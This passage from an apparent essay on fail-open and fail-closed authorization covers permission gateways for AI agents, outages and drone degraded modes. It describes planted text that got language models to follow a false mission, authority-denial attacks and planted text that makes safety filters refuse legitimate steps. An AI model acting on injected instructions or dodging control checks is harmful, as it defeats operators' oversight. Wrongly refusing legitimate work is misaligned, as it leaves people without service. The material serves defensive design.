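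The random wait spreads out requests that could otherwise overload the database. For example, a database might be able to answer 100 requests a second when 1,000 copies restart. If they all send a request in the same second, 900 get no answer, and if those 900 retry every second, the database may be too busy to finish any request. If the copies spread their requests over 20 seconds, the database receives an average of only 50 a second. A military permission server could be overloaded in the same way when an enemy stops jamming and hundreds of drones reconnect at once, which would make the outage last longer than the attack.

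The affected products included Google's services for managing identities and cryptographic keys and for accessing its Gemini AI models. An agent built entirely on Google Cloud could therefore have lost its model, keys and permissions at the same time. Virtual machines that were already running kept running. Google's public status page also went down, so the company didn't post its first report until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and had no way to tell what was wrong.

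### Why Google chose to fail open

Google ended the outage in most regions by bypassing the quota check. It now plans to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that requests can automatically bypass a broken check.

Allowing requests when the check fails is the right default for a quota. If the check is down for three hours, some customers may use more than their share, and Google can bill them or limit their use afterwards. Refusing all requests for that long would stop businesses around the world. Quotas also keep one customer from overloading a service, so someone planning to flood it would have a reason to crash the quota check first, but Google could recover from that too.

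The incident report doesn't specify which of Service Control's other checks would fail open. Failing open would be a bad rule for identity checks, because anyone who could crash the check might then read other customers' files. It would be worse for a weapon, because nobody can reverse a strike.

Google also plans to spread rule changes gradually. Since its engineers needed about ten minutes to find the cause, sending the new rule to one region and waiting ten minutes would probably have spared the other regions. But a provider also relies on fast copying to cancel stolen keys everywhere, and the same delay would give a thief ten more minutes to use one. The provider could send cancellations immediately and delay other changes, although a badly formed cancellation might then cause the same kind of crash.

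An enemy who could add one record to the rules might have deliberately caused the kind of outage that Google caused by accident, without flooding or bombing any servers. A provider therefore has to guard the ability to change the rules at least as carefully as it protects its servers.

### How a permission gateway works

A permission gateway is a program that stands between an AI agent and the tools it uses. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a hospital robot whose movements a language model plans. An operator signs a mission to carry a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The model decides to go there. A gateway would handle that decision in six steps:

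1. Request. The model may express its plan as code or as an ordinary sentence. The gateway translates it into a fixed form that gives the action, the object, the destination and the tool. If something is missing or ambiguous, it refuses or requests clarification instead of guessing.
2. Identity. The gateway verifies the operator's signature and checks that the mission names this robot. A mission signed for a small delivery robot shouldn't work on an industrial arm that accepts the same commands.
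3. Policy. The gateway compares the action with the signed mission, and every condition has to hold. The mission says Station 101, and a notice on a wall can't change it.
4. Freshness. The gateway checks that the mission hasn't expired, that the robot hasn't already completed it, and that nobody has cancelled it. If the gateway works from a stored copy of the rules, the copy must be recent enough.
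5. Decision. The gateway allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. Entering a restricted area, for instance, might require a supervisor's signature as well.
6. Enforcement. The gateway controls the only path to the motors and either passes the command on or blocks it. If the gateway crashes, the robot must not simply carry out whatever the model proposed.

Here the gateway refuses the trip to Station 103. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator has to sign a new mission.

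The steps differ in how much they depend on a network. The robot can verify a signature by itself if it has the operator's public key. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest verifying the mission once at the start and keeping it in protected memory. If the clock and the record of cancelled missions are also on board, jamming needn't stop the delivery, but it would prevent the operator from redirecting the robot with a new mission.

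It is harder to confirm that an approval is still current when time passes between the decision and the action. Shajari's design gives an agent's permissions a new version number whenever they change. A trading order might be approved under version 41 and then wait in a queue while the agent's limit is reduced, which creates version 42. The component that sends orders to the broker would then reject the old approval. If it has no recent enough confirmation of the current version, it must refuse the order or request a complete new check online. If an enemy has cut the link needed for the online check, the component must refuse the order.

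Checking permission again just before the action is safer because nobody can withdraw an order once an outside broker has irrevocably accepted it. But requiring a check both when an order enters the queue and when it leaves gives an enemy two chances to block it.

### What published designs do when a check fails

Sharma's Ethical Hyper-Velocity has the simplest rule. It relies on attestation, in which a machine's hardware proves to a distant authority that the machine is running the approved software and rules. This takes at least 200 milliseconds, which is too slow to repeat for every action, so the machine does it once per period and makes quick local checks in between. In Sharma's healthcare example, the period is 60 seconds. If *t* is the time now, *t*₀ the time of the last successful attestation and *E* the length of the period, the gateway refuses every action when

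*t* − *t*₀ > *E*

An attacker can exploit this rule by sustaining a network cut, as Sharma acknowledges. Even a 30-second cut would stop half the machines until the link returned, if they renew only when their minute is up and their minutes start at random times. A cut of just over a minute would stop them all. A longer renewal period would make the attack harder, but agents would go on using outdated rules for longer.

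Sharma recommends backup routes to the attestation authority and a second site that can take over, and accepts that these don't eliminate the danger. Yet Sharma rates the remaining risk from a long network cut as low in the paper's table of threats. That rating makes sense for the risk of an agent acting on old rules, but not for the risk of all the agents stopping. Sharma puts safety ahead of availability and gives medical monitoring and power grids as examples. These examples are awkward because a patient could be harmed if the monitoring stopped.

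The design can also force an early renewal when a rule must change urgently, for instance because regulators have withdrawn a drug. An attacker who could trigger these resets might keep the machines constantly renewing. Sharma therefore requires a signature on each reset and limits resets to one per half period, or one every 30 seconds in the healthcare example.

Sharma tested the logic with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified model can reach. It found 324 states, including some with the network cut, and the logic allowed no forbidden action in any of them. But the model had only one agent with three possible actions, so it can't show how a large group of agents would stop or recover. A test of a long network cut on real hardware and measurements of the system's speed are planned but not yet done.

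AuthGuard-R, by Chepuri and Srivastava, also fails closed, but it lets a robot keep a small set of emergency actions authorized in advance. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and requesting human help. A robot arm pressing on somebody could then let go even if the gateway's clock had failed, but a delivery of medicine would still be blocked.

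The conditions on emergency actions need to be precise. In an early trial, the gateway let a robot return to base because the mission's rules did not require its battery to be low. Once that condition was added, the gateway rejected the same action. The trial concerned an ordinary mission, but a loosely worded emergency rule would have the same weakness, and an attacker could use it to send a whole fleet home with the gateway's approval.

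AuthGuard-R did well at preventing unauthorized actions. In 240 trials, attackers used untrusted text to try to change a robot's mission. The two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, complied 109 times, and the gateway rejected all 109 actions.

The evidence that the gateway allows legitimate actions is much weaker. It accepted all seven harmless actions in a separate test, but a gateway that wrongly refused a third of legitimate actions would still pass that test about 6 percent of the time. The experiments tested attempts to exceed a mission, not clock or network failures, so the emergency set remains an untested proposal. According to the paper, the security model also doesn't prevent network flooding or denial-of-service attacks on the gateway.

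Another approach is to have several machines contribute to the decision. In *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026), the system releases protected data only if enough of them supply valid signed evidence, and refuses if too few do. The design explicitly considers an attacker who disrupts communication to reduce the evidence. In a simple scheme with seven machines, the number of approvals required would have these effects:

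| Approvals required | Machines an attacker must control to force an approval | Machines an attacker must silence to block every request |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |

In each row, the number of machines an attacker must compromise to forge an authorization and the number it must disable to block one add up to eight. Requiring one more approval therefore makes forgery harder by one machine and denial easier by one. Adding machines can make both attacks harder, but only if a single jammer or cut cable can't cut off several of them at once.

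*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes returning "indeterminate" when evidence is missing or ambiguous, and never inferring permission. This is more informative than a plain refusal because an operator can see that the agent may have had permission and that part of the system may be broken. The action still doesn't happen unless somebody supplies the evidence.

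A gateway can also fail open without any outage. *CATP* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool use locally, so it doesn't need to reach a distant server, but it can allow a request by default if none of its rules match. Shajari's prototype refuses unmatched requests by default. In one test, it refused an unfamiliar kind of trade because nobody had authorized it.

### Authority denial

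Shajari's design reduces an agent's permissions when the evidence behind them no longer applies. An enemy could exploit this by supplying evidence that looks bad for the agent, causing the system itself to withdraw the permissions. This might be called an authority-denial attack. It doesn't require cutting a link or stealing a key, and it can succeed even when every component works as its designers intended.

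The prototype, a trading agent connected to a simulated broker, shows how much an enemy could gain. The agent started with permission to place live orders of up to $10,000. When the test reported market conditions outside those in which the agent had been evaluated, the system cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, even though the agent itself hadn't changed. The agent could then only propose practice orders for a human to approve. An enemy who could make the market monitor report abnormal conditions would get the same result.

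An enemy might also use planted text to deny service. Shajari suggests monitoring whether an agent seems to be following instructions from untrustworthy material, and suspending live trading if it does. The enemy could then stop the trading even if the model ignored the planted instructions, as long as the monitor flagged the agent. The prototype didn't include a test of this kind of suspension.

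The owner's policy determines how much permission the agent loses. When Shajari applied two policies to the same evidence, the cautious one ended live trading, while the more tolerant one let it continue with a $5,000 limit. The tolerant owner would lose less if the alarm were false, but more if the problem were real.

One remedy would be to limit each withdrawal to the tasks that the bad evidence affects. The prototype can't do this fully, because a single version number covers all of an agent's permissions. If an agent has 200 approved actions waiting, 20 for each of ten tasks, a change to one task's permissions invalidates all 200 approvals. Shajari mentions a separate version number for each task as a possible extension. With that change, only 20 approvals would need a new check.

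A single version number also lets an enemy repeatedly invalidate pending approvals by creating and removing a false alarm, because each change in permissions changes the number. In the trading test, the number went from 1 to 2 when the system reduced the permissions and from 2 to 3 when it restored them. Restoring permissions slowly would reduce the switching but prolong the effect of each false alarm, much as it does for a jammed munition.

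Shajari hasn't built or tested the separate version numbers. They would also require a reliable record of which tasks depend on which evidence. If the record omits a connection, an agent may keep a permission it should have lost. Some evidence, such as a report that someone has tampered with the model, affects every task. A capable enemy would try to forge that kind of evidence, and limiting the withdrawal of permissions to affected tasks wouldn't help.

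It also isn't settled which sources of evidence the system should rely on. Requiring two independent monitors to agree would make false alarms harder to create, but a real intruder could then continue until the second monitor detected the intrusion. Shajari describes the automatic collection and vetting of evidence as an open research problem.

Computing speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Shajari found that recalculating an agent's permissions took about 3.6 microseconds on an ordinary laptop processor, fast enough for more than 250,000 recalculations a second. That measurement used a different configuration from the trading test and left out networks, databases and the time needed to gather evidence, which are the parts an enemy would attack.

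### Safety filters that refuse legitimate requests

A safety filter can also stop an agent before it contacts a gateway, by refusing a legitimate request. The filter may be a separate program that screens text or, as with Claude, the model's own trained tendency to refuse. An enemy could try to provoke refusals with planted text, as in the earlier example of the captured documents.

Chepuri and Srivastava cite research on a related attack on robots, semantic denial of service, in which false but plausible warnings can keep a robot stopped or distracted. They list this kind of interference as a threat, but it wasn't among the six types of attack in their 240 trials. Their gateway would offer little protection against it because it can block an action but can't make the model propose one.

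Long tasks are especially vulnerable because each step is another chance for the filter to refuse. If the filter wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless steps and the errors are independent, an agent completes a 50-step task without a refusal about 61 percent of the time (0.99^50). If an attacker raises the error rate to 5 percent, that falls to about 8 percent. An agent that can rephrase a refused step and try again would finish more often, though planted text that stays in its memory could trigger the filter each time.

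Dividing up the work can also limit the damage. If an office gives a model 500 documents in ten batches of 50, an enemy who gets one document that triggers a refusal into each of five batches could make the model refuse half the work. If the model reads the documents one at a time, the office loses only those five. But the model then can't compare documents as it reads them, and some of what an intelligence analyst wants to know may only appear when they are compared.

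## Refuse or proceed: comparing the cases

The table compares what happened in the main cases when an authorization check could not be completed or a link it depended on was lost. It also includes a heating failure in Lappeenranta, Finland. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* uses this failure to show how a reaction to an outage can cause the damage. An attack flooded a heating system's internet connection. The heaters couldn't reach the remote service and kept rebooting to restore the connection, until the heating shut down.

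| Case | What was lost | Cause | Default | Duration | Effect | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bombers, 1961 | Lines to the warning radars | Fault at one site in Colorado | Get ready, but attack only on a further order | 4 minutes | Armed bombers taxied | Radio contact with a B-52 |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | IFF reply | Probably a power failure | Fire at an apparent missile that doesn't reply | Probably the whole flight | Two killed | Procedures for failed IFF, not used |
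| Minuteman missiles, 2010 | Contact with 50 missiles | Loose circuit card | Refuse to launch without a code | 45 minutes | Ground crews lost control | Airborne control center |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Trust in certificates | Intruder | Proceed for a short time | About a week and a half | Minor disruption | Other suppliers' certificates |
| Lappeenranta heating, 2016 | Link to a remote service | Flood of junk traffic | Reboot and try again | About a week | Heating off | Manual reconnection behind a firewall |
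| Estonian identity cards, 2017 | Trust in the cards' keys | Design flaw | Proceed for nine weeks, then refuse | Until each owner updated | 760,000 cards suspended | Mobile-ID |
| Viasat modems, 2022 | Satellite internet | Attack attributed to Russia | Stay offline | Days to weeks | Ukrainian forces lost a reserve link | Landlines |
| German wind turbines, 2022 | Remote monitoring | The same attack | Keep generating | Up to about two months | Owners couldn't see faults | Each turbine's own controller |
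| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Reliable IFF and shared tracks | Software and network faults | None fixed; the crew fired | On and off for weeks | One jet destroyed | Radio warnings, too late |
| Ukrainian registers, 2024 | Property and other records | Hackers, and the ministry's own shutdown | Refuse most transactions | 32 days | Property deals stopped | Paper, entered later |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | Approval of requests | Faulty update | Refuse | 40 minutes to 3 hours | Customers worldwide lost services | Engineers bypassed the check |
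| Daejeon data center, 2025 | 709 government systems | Fire, and a protective shutdown | Refuse | Up to 95 days | Public services stopped | Hotline, web forms, messaging apps |
| Russian Starlink terminals, 2026 | Satellite internet | SpaceX, at Ukraine's request | Refuse unlisted terminals | 3 to 6 months, until replacements worked | Slower, less precise operations | Radios, cable, Russian satellites |
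| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Right to use the model | The government itself | Keep running during a phase-out | 180 days | No sudden stop known | Other suppliers' models |

Half of these cases began with an accident or a design flaw, so they are good evidence of how systems fail but weaker evidence of how an enemy would exploit the failure. In five of all the cases (DigiNotar, Estonia, the Ukrainian registers, Daejeon and Claude), some of the refusals came from the owners or authorities themselves.

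The outages that ended within hours left the equipment and data intact, and engineers could reach the fault. In the long outages, people had to replace thousands of devices, rebuild a data center or find a new supplier. The fallbacks that worked, such as landlines in Ukraine and a telephone hotline in South Korea, didn't share the part that had failed. In the two shootdowns, people could have identified the aircraft in other ways, but they didn't know that their IFF was unreliable.

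The only deaths in the table that an inquiry has traced to a missing check happened when the Patriot crew proceeded and fired. Refusals mostly caused delays and financial losses. This comparison makes refusal look safer than it is, because waiting wasn't dangerous in most of these cases. It was dangerous for the Russian soldiers who lost Starlink, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many died as a result.

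### A simple cost model

Massacci notes that a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue tells organizations with industrial control systems to choose whether those systems fail open or closed, but that it doesn't explain how. The comparison of consequences for a Patriot crew facing a silent aircraft also applies to authorization checks in general.

During an outage, let *q* be the share of requests that are legitimate. Let *L* be the cost of blocking a legitimate request and *H* the cost of allowing an illegitimate one. Refusing everything then costs *q* × *L* per request on average, and allowing everything costs (1 − *q*) × *H*. Proceeding is better only if

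*q* > *H* / (*L* + *H*)

For example, let *L* be 10 and *H* be 1,000, so that a wrong permission does a hundred times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The threshold is then about 0.990. If 99.5 percent of requests are legitimate, the expected harm per request is 9.95 from refusing and 5 from proceeding, so proceeding is better. If an attacker adds false requests until only 95 percent are legitimate, the expected harm per request is 9.5 from refusing and 50 from proceeding, so refusing is better.

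A few more false requests can reverse the result. Suppose that 995 of 1,000 requests are legitimate and five are false. Refusing them all causes 9,950 units of harm, and proceeding with them all causes 5,000. Five more false requests raise the harm from proceeding to 10,000. The harm from refusing stays at 9,950 however many false requests arrive, because the system still blocks the same 995 legitimate ones.

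The owner usually can't measure *q* during an outage, because it relied on the broken check to tell legitimate requests from false ones. But the outage itself is evidence about *q*, since an attacker may have caused it. Suppose that *q* is 0.995 in accidental outages and 0.95 in attacks, that both kinds of outage bring the same number of requests, and that the owner can't tell them apart. Proceeding is then the better default only if fewer than about one outage in nine is an attack. An online shop in peacetime probably meets that condition and an army at war probably doesn't, so the shop's default may be wrong for the army.

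The same arithmetic can test Sharma's claim that in safety-critical settings, halting an agent is strictly preferable to letting it act under rules it can't verify. Sharma's example is a cut in the permitted dose of vincristine, a cancer drug, for children. Under the old rules, an assumed 0.03 percent of the agents' recommendations would be potentially toxic. That makes *q* 0.9997, so halting is better only if a toxic recommendation does more than about 3,300 times as much harm as a blocked one. That ratio is plausible if a doctor can look up the dose by hand, because a blocked recommendation then delays treatment by a few minutes, while an overdose can kill a child. If the agent were controlling a ventilator, blocking it could also kill the patient.

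### What each default offers an attacker

If a system refuses requests during an outage, anyone who can cause an outage can stop it. At 995 legitimate requests an hour, the system in the example loses 9,950 for every hour that an enemy keeps the link down, even if the enemy submits no requests. A false report of trouble can also stop a system, as it could with Shajari's trading agent. Google's guide to resilient design recommends that servers detect their own failures, partly because an attacker could fake an outside signal and stop a whole fleet.

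If the system proceeds during an outage, an attacker can bypass the authorization check by causing one. MITRE's *CWE-636*, the catalogue entry on failing open, gives the example of a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. An attacker can send false addresses until the switch's address table overflows. Some switches then send every message to every machine, so the attacker can read them all.

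Bypassing a check is usually harder than causing paralysis, because the attacker also has to get false requests into the system. In the example, proceeding does less harm than refusing as long as the attacker adds fewer than five false requests an hour. A thief with a stolen login could easily exceed that in a payments office. It would be harder with a circling munition, because its requests come from what its own sensors detect, and the enemy would have to deceive them with decoys.

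An attacker who has learned the default can choose an attack that exploits it. Designers should therefore compare the worst that a capable enemy could do under each default, not only the average harm from past outages. For the payments office, that means comparing a week in which nobody gets paid with an hour in which thieves send money abroad. The result may differ for payments that the bank can recall.

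The default also affects how often outages happen. An enemy who knows that drones turn back when jammed has more reason to jam them, so peacetime records will understate how often the link fails in war.

### Keeping the default secret

A designer might want to keep the default secret, because an attacker who doesn't know it can't tailor the attack to it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against relying on a secret design in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They thought protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and that keeping a widely distributed system secret was unrealistic. In a footnote, they acknowledged that people used to military security often disagree, because secrecy can make an attack harder and more likely to be detected.

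A default is especially hard to hide because an enemy can jam one drone and watch what it does. Hiding it also helps little if the enemy can cut the link and send false requests at the same time, since one of the two will do damage whichever default the designer chose. Secrecy helps more when false requests are risky to send. For example, a spy who uses a stolen login during an outage, hoping the system will let every request through, may leave a record that exposes him if the system refuses.

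Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soldiers need to know what their own weapons will do when the link fails. An enemy may be less inclined to jam weapons that will strike anyway, but only if it knows they will.

Saltzer and Schroeder also mention a researcher named Hollingsworth, who suggested building apparent flaws into a system and monitoring who tries to exploit them. A military could set up a dummy permission server that appears to fail open and use it to find out who is looking for a way around the real one.

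### When delay can't be undone

When a request can wait, refusing often seems safer because the user can ask again later, whereas nobody can take back a missile strike. A refusal can be just as final when the request is urgent. For example, if a ship has one minute to shoot down an incoming missile, a two-minute outage of a fail-closed system prevents the ship from firing in time.

In the model, *L* can therefore be as large as *H*. If both are 1,000, the threshold falls from 0.990 to 0.5. Even after the attacker has reduced *q* to 0.95, the expected loss per request is 950 for refusing, compared with 50 for proceeding.

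*L* can also grow during an outage, so a default that is right for the first hour may be wrong by the second week. A pension payment that arrives a day late is a nuisance, but if it is two months late, someone may lose her apartment.

Attackers could exploit an exception for urgent requests by making theirs look urgent. The system would need evidence of urgency that doesn't come from whoever is asking, such as a radar track of an incoming missile. Even radar evidence can be wrong, as when a Patriot system's computer classified a Tornado jet as a missile.

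### Outages caused by insiders

The person who blocks the authorization check may be on the same side as the system's owner. A general might want to use armed drones that need permission from a civilian ministry's server. He can't forge the ministry's signature, but if the drones proceed whenever they can't reach the server, he only needs someone to unplug it. He can then blame a technical fault or the enemy. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, and such people often have access to the cables and server rooms. The loose card that cut off 50 missiles in Wyoming was an accident, but a technician could have loosened it on purpose.

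None of the cases in the table involved a plot like this. In the closest parallel, the Dutch Tax Administration had a good reason to block Microsoft's update during the DigiNotar crisis, but the same method would work for an agency with bad intentions.

One protection is to require more than a loss of communication before a system can proceed without authorization. The head of Strategic Air Command also needed confirmation of a nuclear attack before using his advance authority, so he couldn't have used it just by cutting his own telephone line. A fail-open AI system could have a similar condition, provided the people who supply evidence of an enemy attack are not the people who want the system to proceed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege supports this, since a lock that needs two keys, held by different people, protects against a single dishonest person.

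A tamperproof record of who disconnected the server would also help. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this kind of record to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can still get at the papers, but the next user will see the damage. But such a record deters only people who expect to be held accountable, and the leader of a successful coup may not.

Refusing by default removes a general's incentive to unplug the server, but it gives more power to whoever runs the server. An official at headquarters who supported a coup could immobilize every unit that tried to stop it. The choice of default therefore depends partly on whether a country has more reason to distrust its field commanders or its headquarters.

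### The case for refusing

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser, is that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. Their best argument for it is that wrongful refusals get noticed. A rightful user whom the designer left off the list of permitted users will complain, and someone will fix the list, but a person the designer forgot to exclude may have access for years without anyone noticing. Outages are similar. Google's engineers noticed their failed quota check quickly, partly because it was refusing so many requests, whereas a check that silently let everything through might stay broken for months.

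Military writers add that some actions should never happen without an affirmative decision. Oktenli, whose Modern War Institute essay recommends aborting when authorization doesn't arrive in time, gives the example of a loitering munition striking near protected civilian infrastructure. The commander may lose a target if the system aborts, but if it proceeds, he is responsible for deaths he never had a chance to prevent.

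Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle rests on an unstated assumption that people use computers to get information. In that case, a user whose request is refused still has whatever information she had before, so the refusal does no harm. But software now controls heaters, cars and aircraft, which can do damage while their users are locked out.

His most serious example is the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, when the pilots struggled to override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor data. The comparison is loose, because the pilots weren't waiting for a computer to verify their authority. But the crash shows that letting a machine continue what it is doing can be deadly, so a designer who wants the system to refuse has to consider what state the machine will be in afterwards.

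Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also gives less support to automatic refusal than people often assume. It counts denial of use as a security violation, alongside stealing information and tampering with it, and one of its examples is firing a bullet into a computer. It describes its principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Its fail-safe defaults principle is mainly about requests that nobody has approved. In an outage, somebody may well have approved the request, but the system can't confirm it.

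The argument from mistakes is still strong for ordinary software, where a wrong refusal is visible and someone can usually correct it in time. It is weaker in battle, where the people who notice the refusal may die before anyone corrects it.

### The case for proceeding

Reliability engineers expect things to break all the time, and users still need to work when they do. According to Google's guide, this aim conflicts with security. If a system built for maximum reliability fails to load its list of permitted users, it should serve whatever it can and let everyone in, whereas a system built for maximum security should let nobody in.

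The best argument for letting everyone in is that most outages are accidents and nearly everyone affected is entitled to what they are asking for. Refusing them all does certain harm to prevent harm that may never occur.

*Reliability, Security, and AI Risk* explains why the argument doesn't carry over to systems with enemies. A reliability engineer assumes that something will eventually go wrong, while a security engineer has to assume that someone may be trying to cause a failure at any time. A door lock that releases when the power fails lets people out in an accident, but it also lets in a burglar who cuts the power.

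Google's guide recommends that each organization first decide on the minimum security it will never give up, and then make the checks that enforce that minimum reliable. For instance, engineers can mark messages to the permission server so that an overloaded network drops other traffic first. This helps against congestion and some floods of junk requests, but not if the enemy has cut the cable or is jamming the whole radio channel.

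Failing open can also become riskier over time. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), which reproduces a Google report, a disconnected device cut part of Google's network off from its control system on 18 July 2025. The network kept carrying traffic, as designed, and at 7:39 a.m. Pacific time customers were unaffected. Eleven minutes later the network's layout changed. Without up-to-date control, the network sent traffic along poor routes and lost some data. A drone that proceeds on an old approval runs a similar risk.

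Armies have their own reason to favor proceeding, because an enemy with enough jammers can beat an army that stops whenever it loses contact. Officers therefore learn the purpose behind their orders, called commander's intent, and are expected to pursue it when nobody can reach them. Oktenli's Modern War Institute essay on jamming cites an earlier article there that argued for giving uncrewed systems something similar.

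The usual reply is that commander's intent works because an officer can recognize when an order no longer serves its purpose. A lieutenant ordered to destroy a bridge to stop enemy tanks will reconsider if he finds refugees on it and no tanks for miles. A drone will call off the attack only if somebody anticipated the situation and its software can detect it. But officers make terrible mistakes too, and the reply will be weaker if AI systems become better at recognizing such situations. At present, the military case for proceeding is strongest for tasks in which a mistake does little harm, such as scouting, and weakest for choosing whom to attack.

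### What the model leaves out

People disagree about *L* and *H*, and often they have a stake in the answer. A platoon under fire will rate the harm from a blocked drone strike much higher than a diplomat who has to explain dead civilians. Even if both agree that *q* is 0.99 and *L* is 10, they may disagree about *H*. If the platoon's commander sets *H* at 500, the threshold is about 0.980 and the drone should proceed, but if the diplomat sets it at 5,000, the threshold is about 0.998 and the drone should refuse. They can use the model to trace their disagreement to *H*, but they need other grounds for choosing its value.

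They may also disagree about *q*, because they define legitimate use differently. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to rule out two of those purposes. Even with a perfect record of every request, they would have counted different requests as illegitimate.

The model also assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. Oktenli points out that an autonomous system can do serious harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, such as moving somewhere, scanning something and opening something. Refusals can combine in the same way. One blocked payment to a farmer is an inconvenience, but if a government blocks all payments to farmers for a season, farms may go bankrupt.

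The most important omission is that requests differ, so a single default can be much worse than two. Suppose a drone force makes 900 requests to reposition and 100 requests to strike, and that 99 percent of each kind are legitimate. For repositioning, *L* and *H* are both 10. For a strike, *L* is 100 and *H* is 100,000. These are the total costs:

| Default during the outage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Proceed with everything | 100,090 |
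| Refuse everything | 18,810 |
| Allow repositioning, refuse strikes | 9,990 |

Almost all of the remaining 9,990 comes from the 99 legitimate strikes the force can't carry out, so jamming still protects the enemy's targets.

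## Degraded modes: what remains permitted

The default that worked best for the drone force was the mixed one, which let drones reposition during an outage but not strike. This is a simple degraded mode. To be usable, it also needs rules for what triggers it, who may approve actions that aren't on the permitted list, how long it lasts, what the system records and what ends it.

Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, answers most of these questions for military sensors and drones. Before a mission, people responsible for command, law and safety sign a package of rules, which the machine carries with it. Its authority then shrinks the longer it goes without verification:

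| Time since last verification | What the machine may still do |
|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Everything the package allows |
| 24 to 48 hours | Sense, classify and report, but not recommend attacks |
| 48 to 72 hours | Sense passively and report its status |
| Over 72 hours | Protect itself and transmit a beacon |

A separate component enforces the list so that the AI model can't bypass it, and nobody may change the rules while the machine is offline.

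The schedule uses time as a stand-in for risk, and it fits Campbell's two examples badly. The surveillance drones fly for 8 to 12 hours, so they would land before the first reduction. The ground sensors stay out for 30 days with very little contact, and one that went unverified for more than three days would only transmit a beacon. Campbell lets each mission set its own thresholds, which could fix this. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and its performance figures are estimates, not measurements of a working system.

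It is hard to recognize when to enter a degraded mode. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, a concept paper by US and British defense researchers Chan, Santry and Hawkins, warns that soldiers often don't realize their radios have stopped getting through. It recommends software that watches for lost messages and sudden delays. It also recommends that each unit have a PACE plan, an ordered list of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency ways to communicate. Some cuts are deliberate, as when a unit goes silent to hide, and commanders have to delegate authority before these begin.

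### An armed surveillance aircraft

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft watches a road and carries two missiles. Its degraded mode might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No valid signed message on any link for 60 seconds |
| Still permitted | Fly inside the approved area, watch, record, track, try backup links, return to base |
| Strikes | Only on a vehicle that the operator approved less than two minutes ago and the camera has followed ever since |
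| Who may approve other strikes | The operator, or a named ground team whose key the crew loaded before takeoff |
| Time limit | Two minutes for strikes; until fuel runs low for everything else |
| Record | Every action, every refusal and the time of the last valid message |
| End | A steady link, and a new approval for each target |

The time limits differ because the risks differ. An approval to strike quickly becomes outdated, but watching the road is about as harmless in the fifth hour as in the first. If the aircraft had to return to base after 40 minutes without a link, an enemy could prevent six hours of surveillance with 40 minutes of jamming.

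The ground team gives the aircraft a second source of approval, over a short-range radio that a distant jammer may not reach. The enemy could capture the team's key, so it should cover only this road and expire when the flight ends.

Recording refusals lets a commander see how often a degraded mode blocks strikes that operators would have approved. If an aircraft refused 30 strikes in a month and operators would have approved 28 of them, the commander has a reason to change the rules before the next flight.

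### A payments agent

An AI agent that pays pensions, farm aid and suppliers needs a different list:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Permission server out of reach for 15 minutes, or list of cancelled permits more than an hour old |
| Still permitted | Regular payments to the same person and account as last month, for no more than last month's amount |
| Refused | New recipients, changed accounts, larger sums, payments abroad |
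| Who may approve exceptions | Two officials from different departments, by phone or on paper, up to a daily cap |
| Time limit | Ten working days, after which a minister must renew the mode |
| Record | Recipient, amount, rule and approver, on a machine outside the network |
| End | The server is back, and staff have compared its records with the agent's |

A thief who planned the outage would change some account numbers just before it. The agent compares each payment with last month's and holds any whose account number has changed. This also delays payment to a pensioner who has just changed banks, unless she reaches the two officials. The agent will still pay a few people who died last week, but the government can often recover that money.

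Campbell's schedule only reduces authority. The harm from refusing payments grows with time, so after two weeks the ministry may want to raise the officials' daily cap. It should leave the agent's own list unchanged, or an enemy could loosen the agent's limits by prolonging the outage.

Staff have to compare records before the agent resumes normal operation, because an official may have paid a farmer by phone in the first week and the same payment may still be in the agent's queue.

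### How long a stored permit should last

During an outage, a system can use a stored permit until it expires. Suppose permits last 24 hours and the system renews them every hour. The permit is at most an hour old when an outage begins, so the system can keep operating through any outage shorter than 23 hours. But if an enemy captures a unit just after a renewal, or somebody authorizes one by mistake, and no cancellation can reach it, the unit keeps its authority for up to 24 hours. Two-hour permits reduce that period to two hours, but then the system is sure to keep operating only through outages shorter than one hour.

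If a permit has lifetime *T* and is renewed at intervals of *r*, its guaranteed endurance is *T* − *r* and the longest exposure is *T*. Renewing more often therefore adds endurance without adding exposure. A two-hour permit renewed every ten minutes survives any outage shorter than an hour and 50 minutes. Frequent renewal also increases traffic, which adds load to the server and, in a weapon, gives the enemy more transmissions to locate.

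The exposure counts from the last renewal. If nobody notices a capture for three days and the captor keeps the unit connected, the server will continue renewing the permit, and the total exposure can reach four days.

The best lifetime depends on how long the jamming is likely to last and how much harm a captured unit can do. Suppose that a force suffers one outage a week, lasting *m* hours on average, with many short outages and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Each hour in which the force has no valid permits costs *W*. The enemy also captures one unit a week, which does *K* of harm for every hour that its permit lasts. If units renew so often that they start each outage with a nearly full permit, the expected weekly cost is

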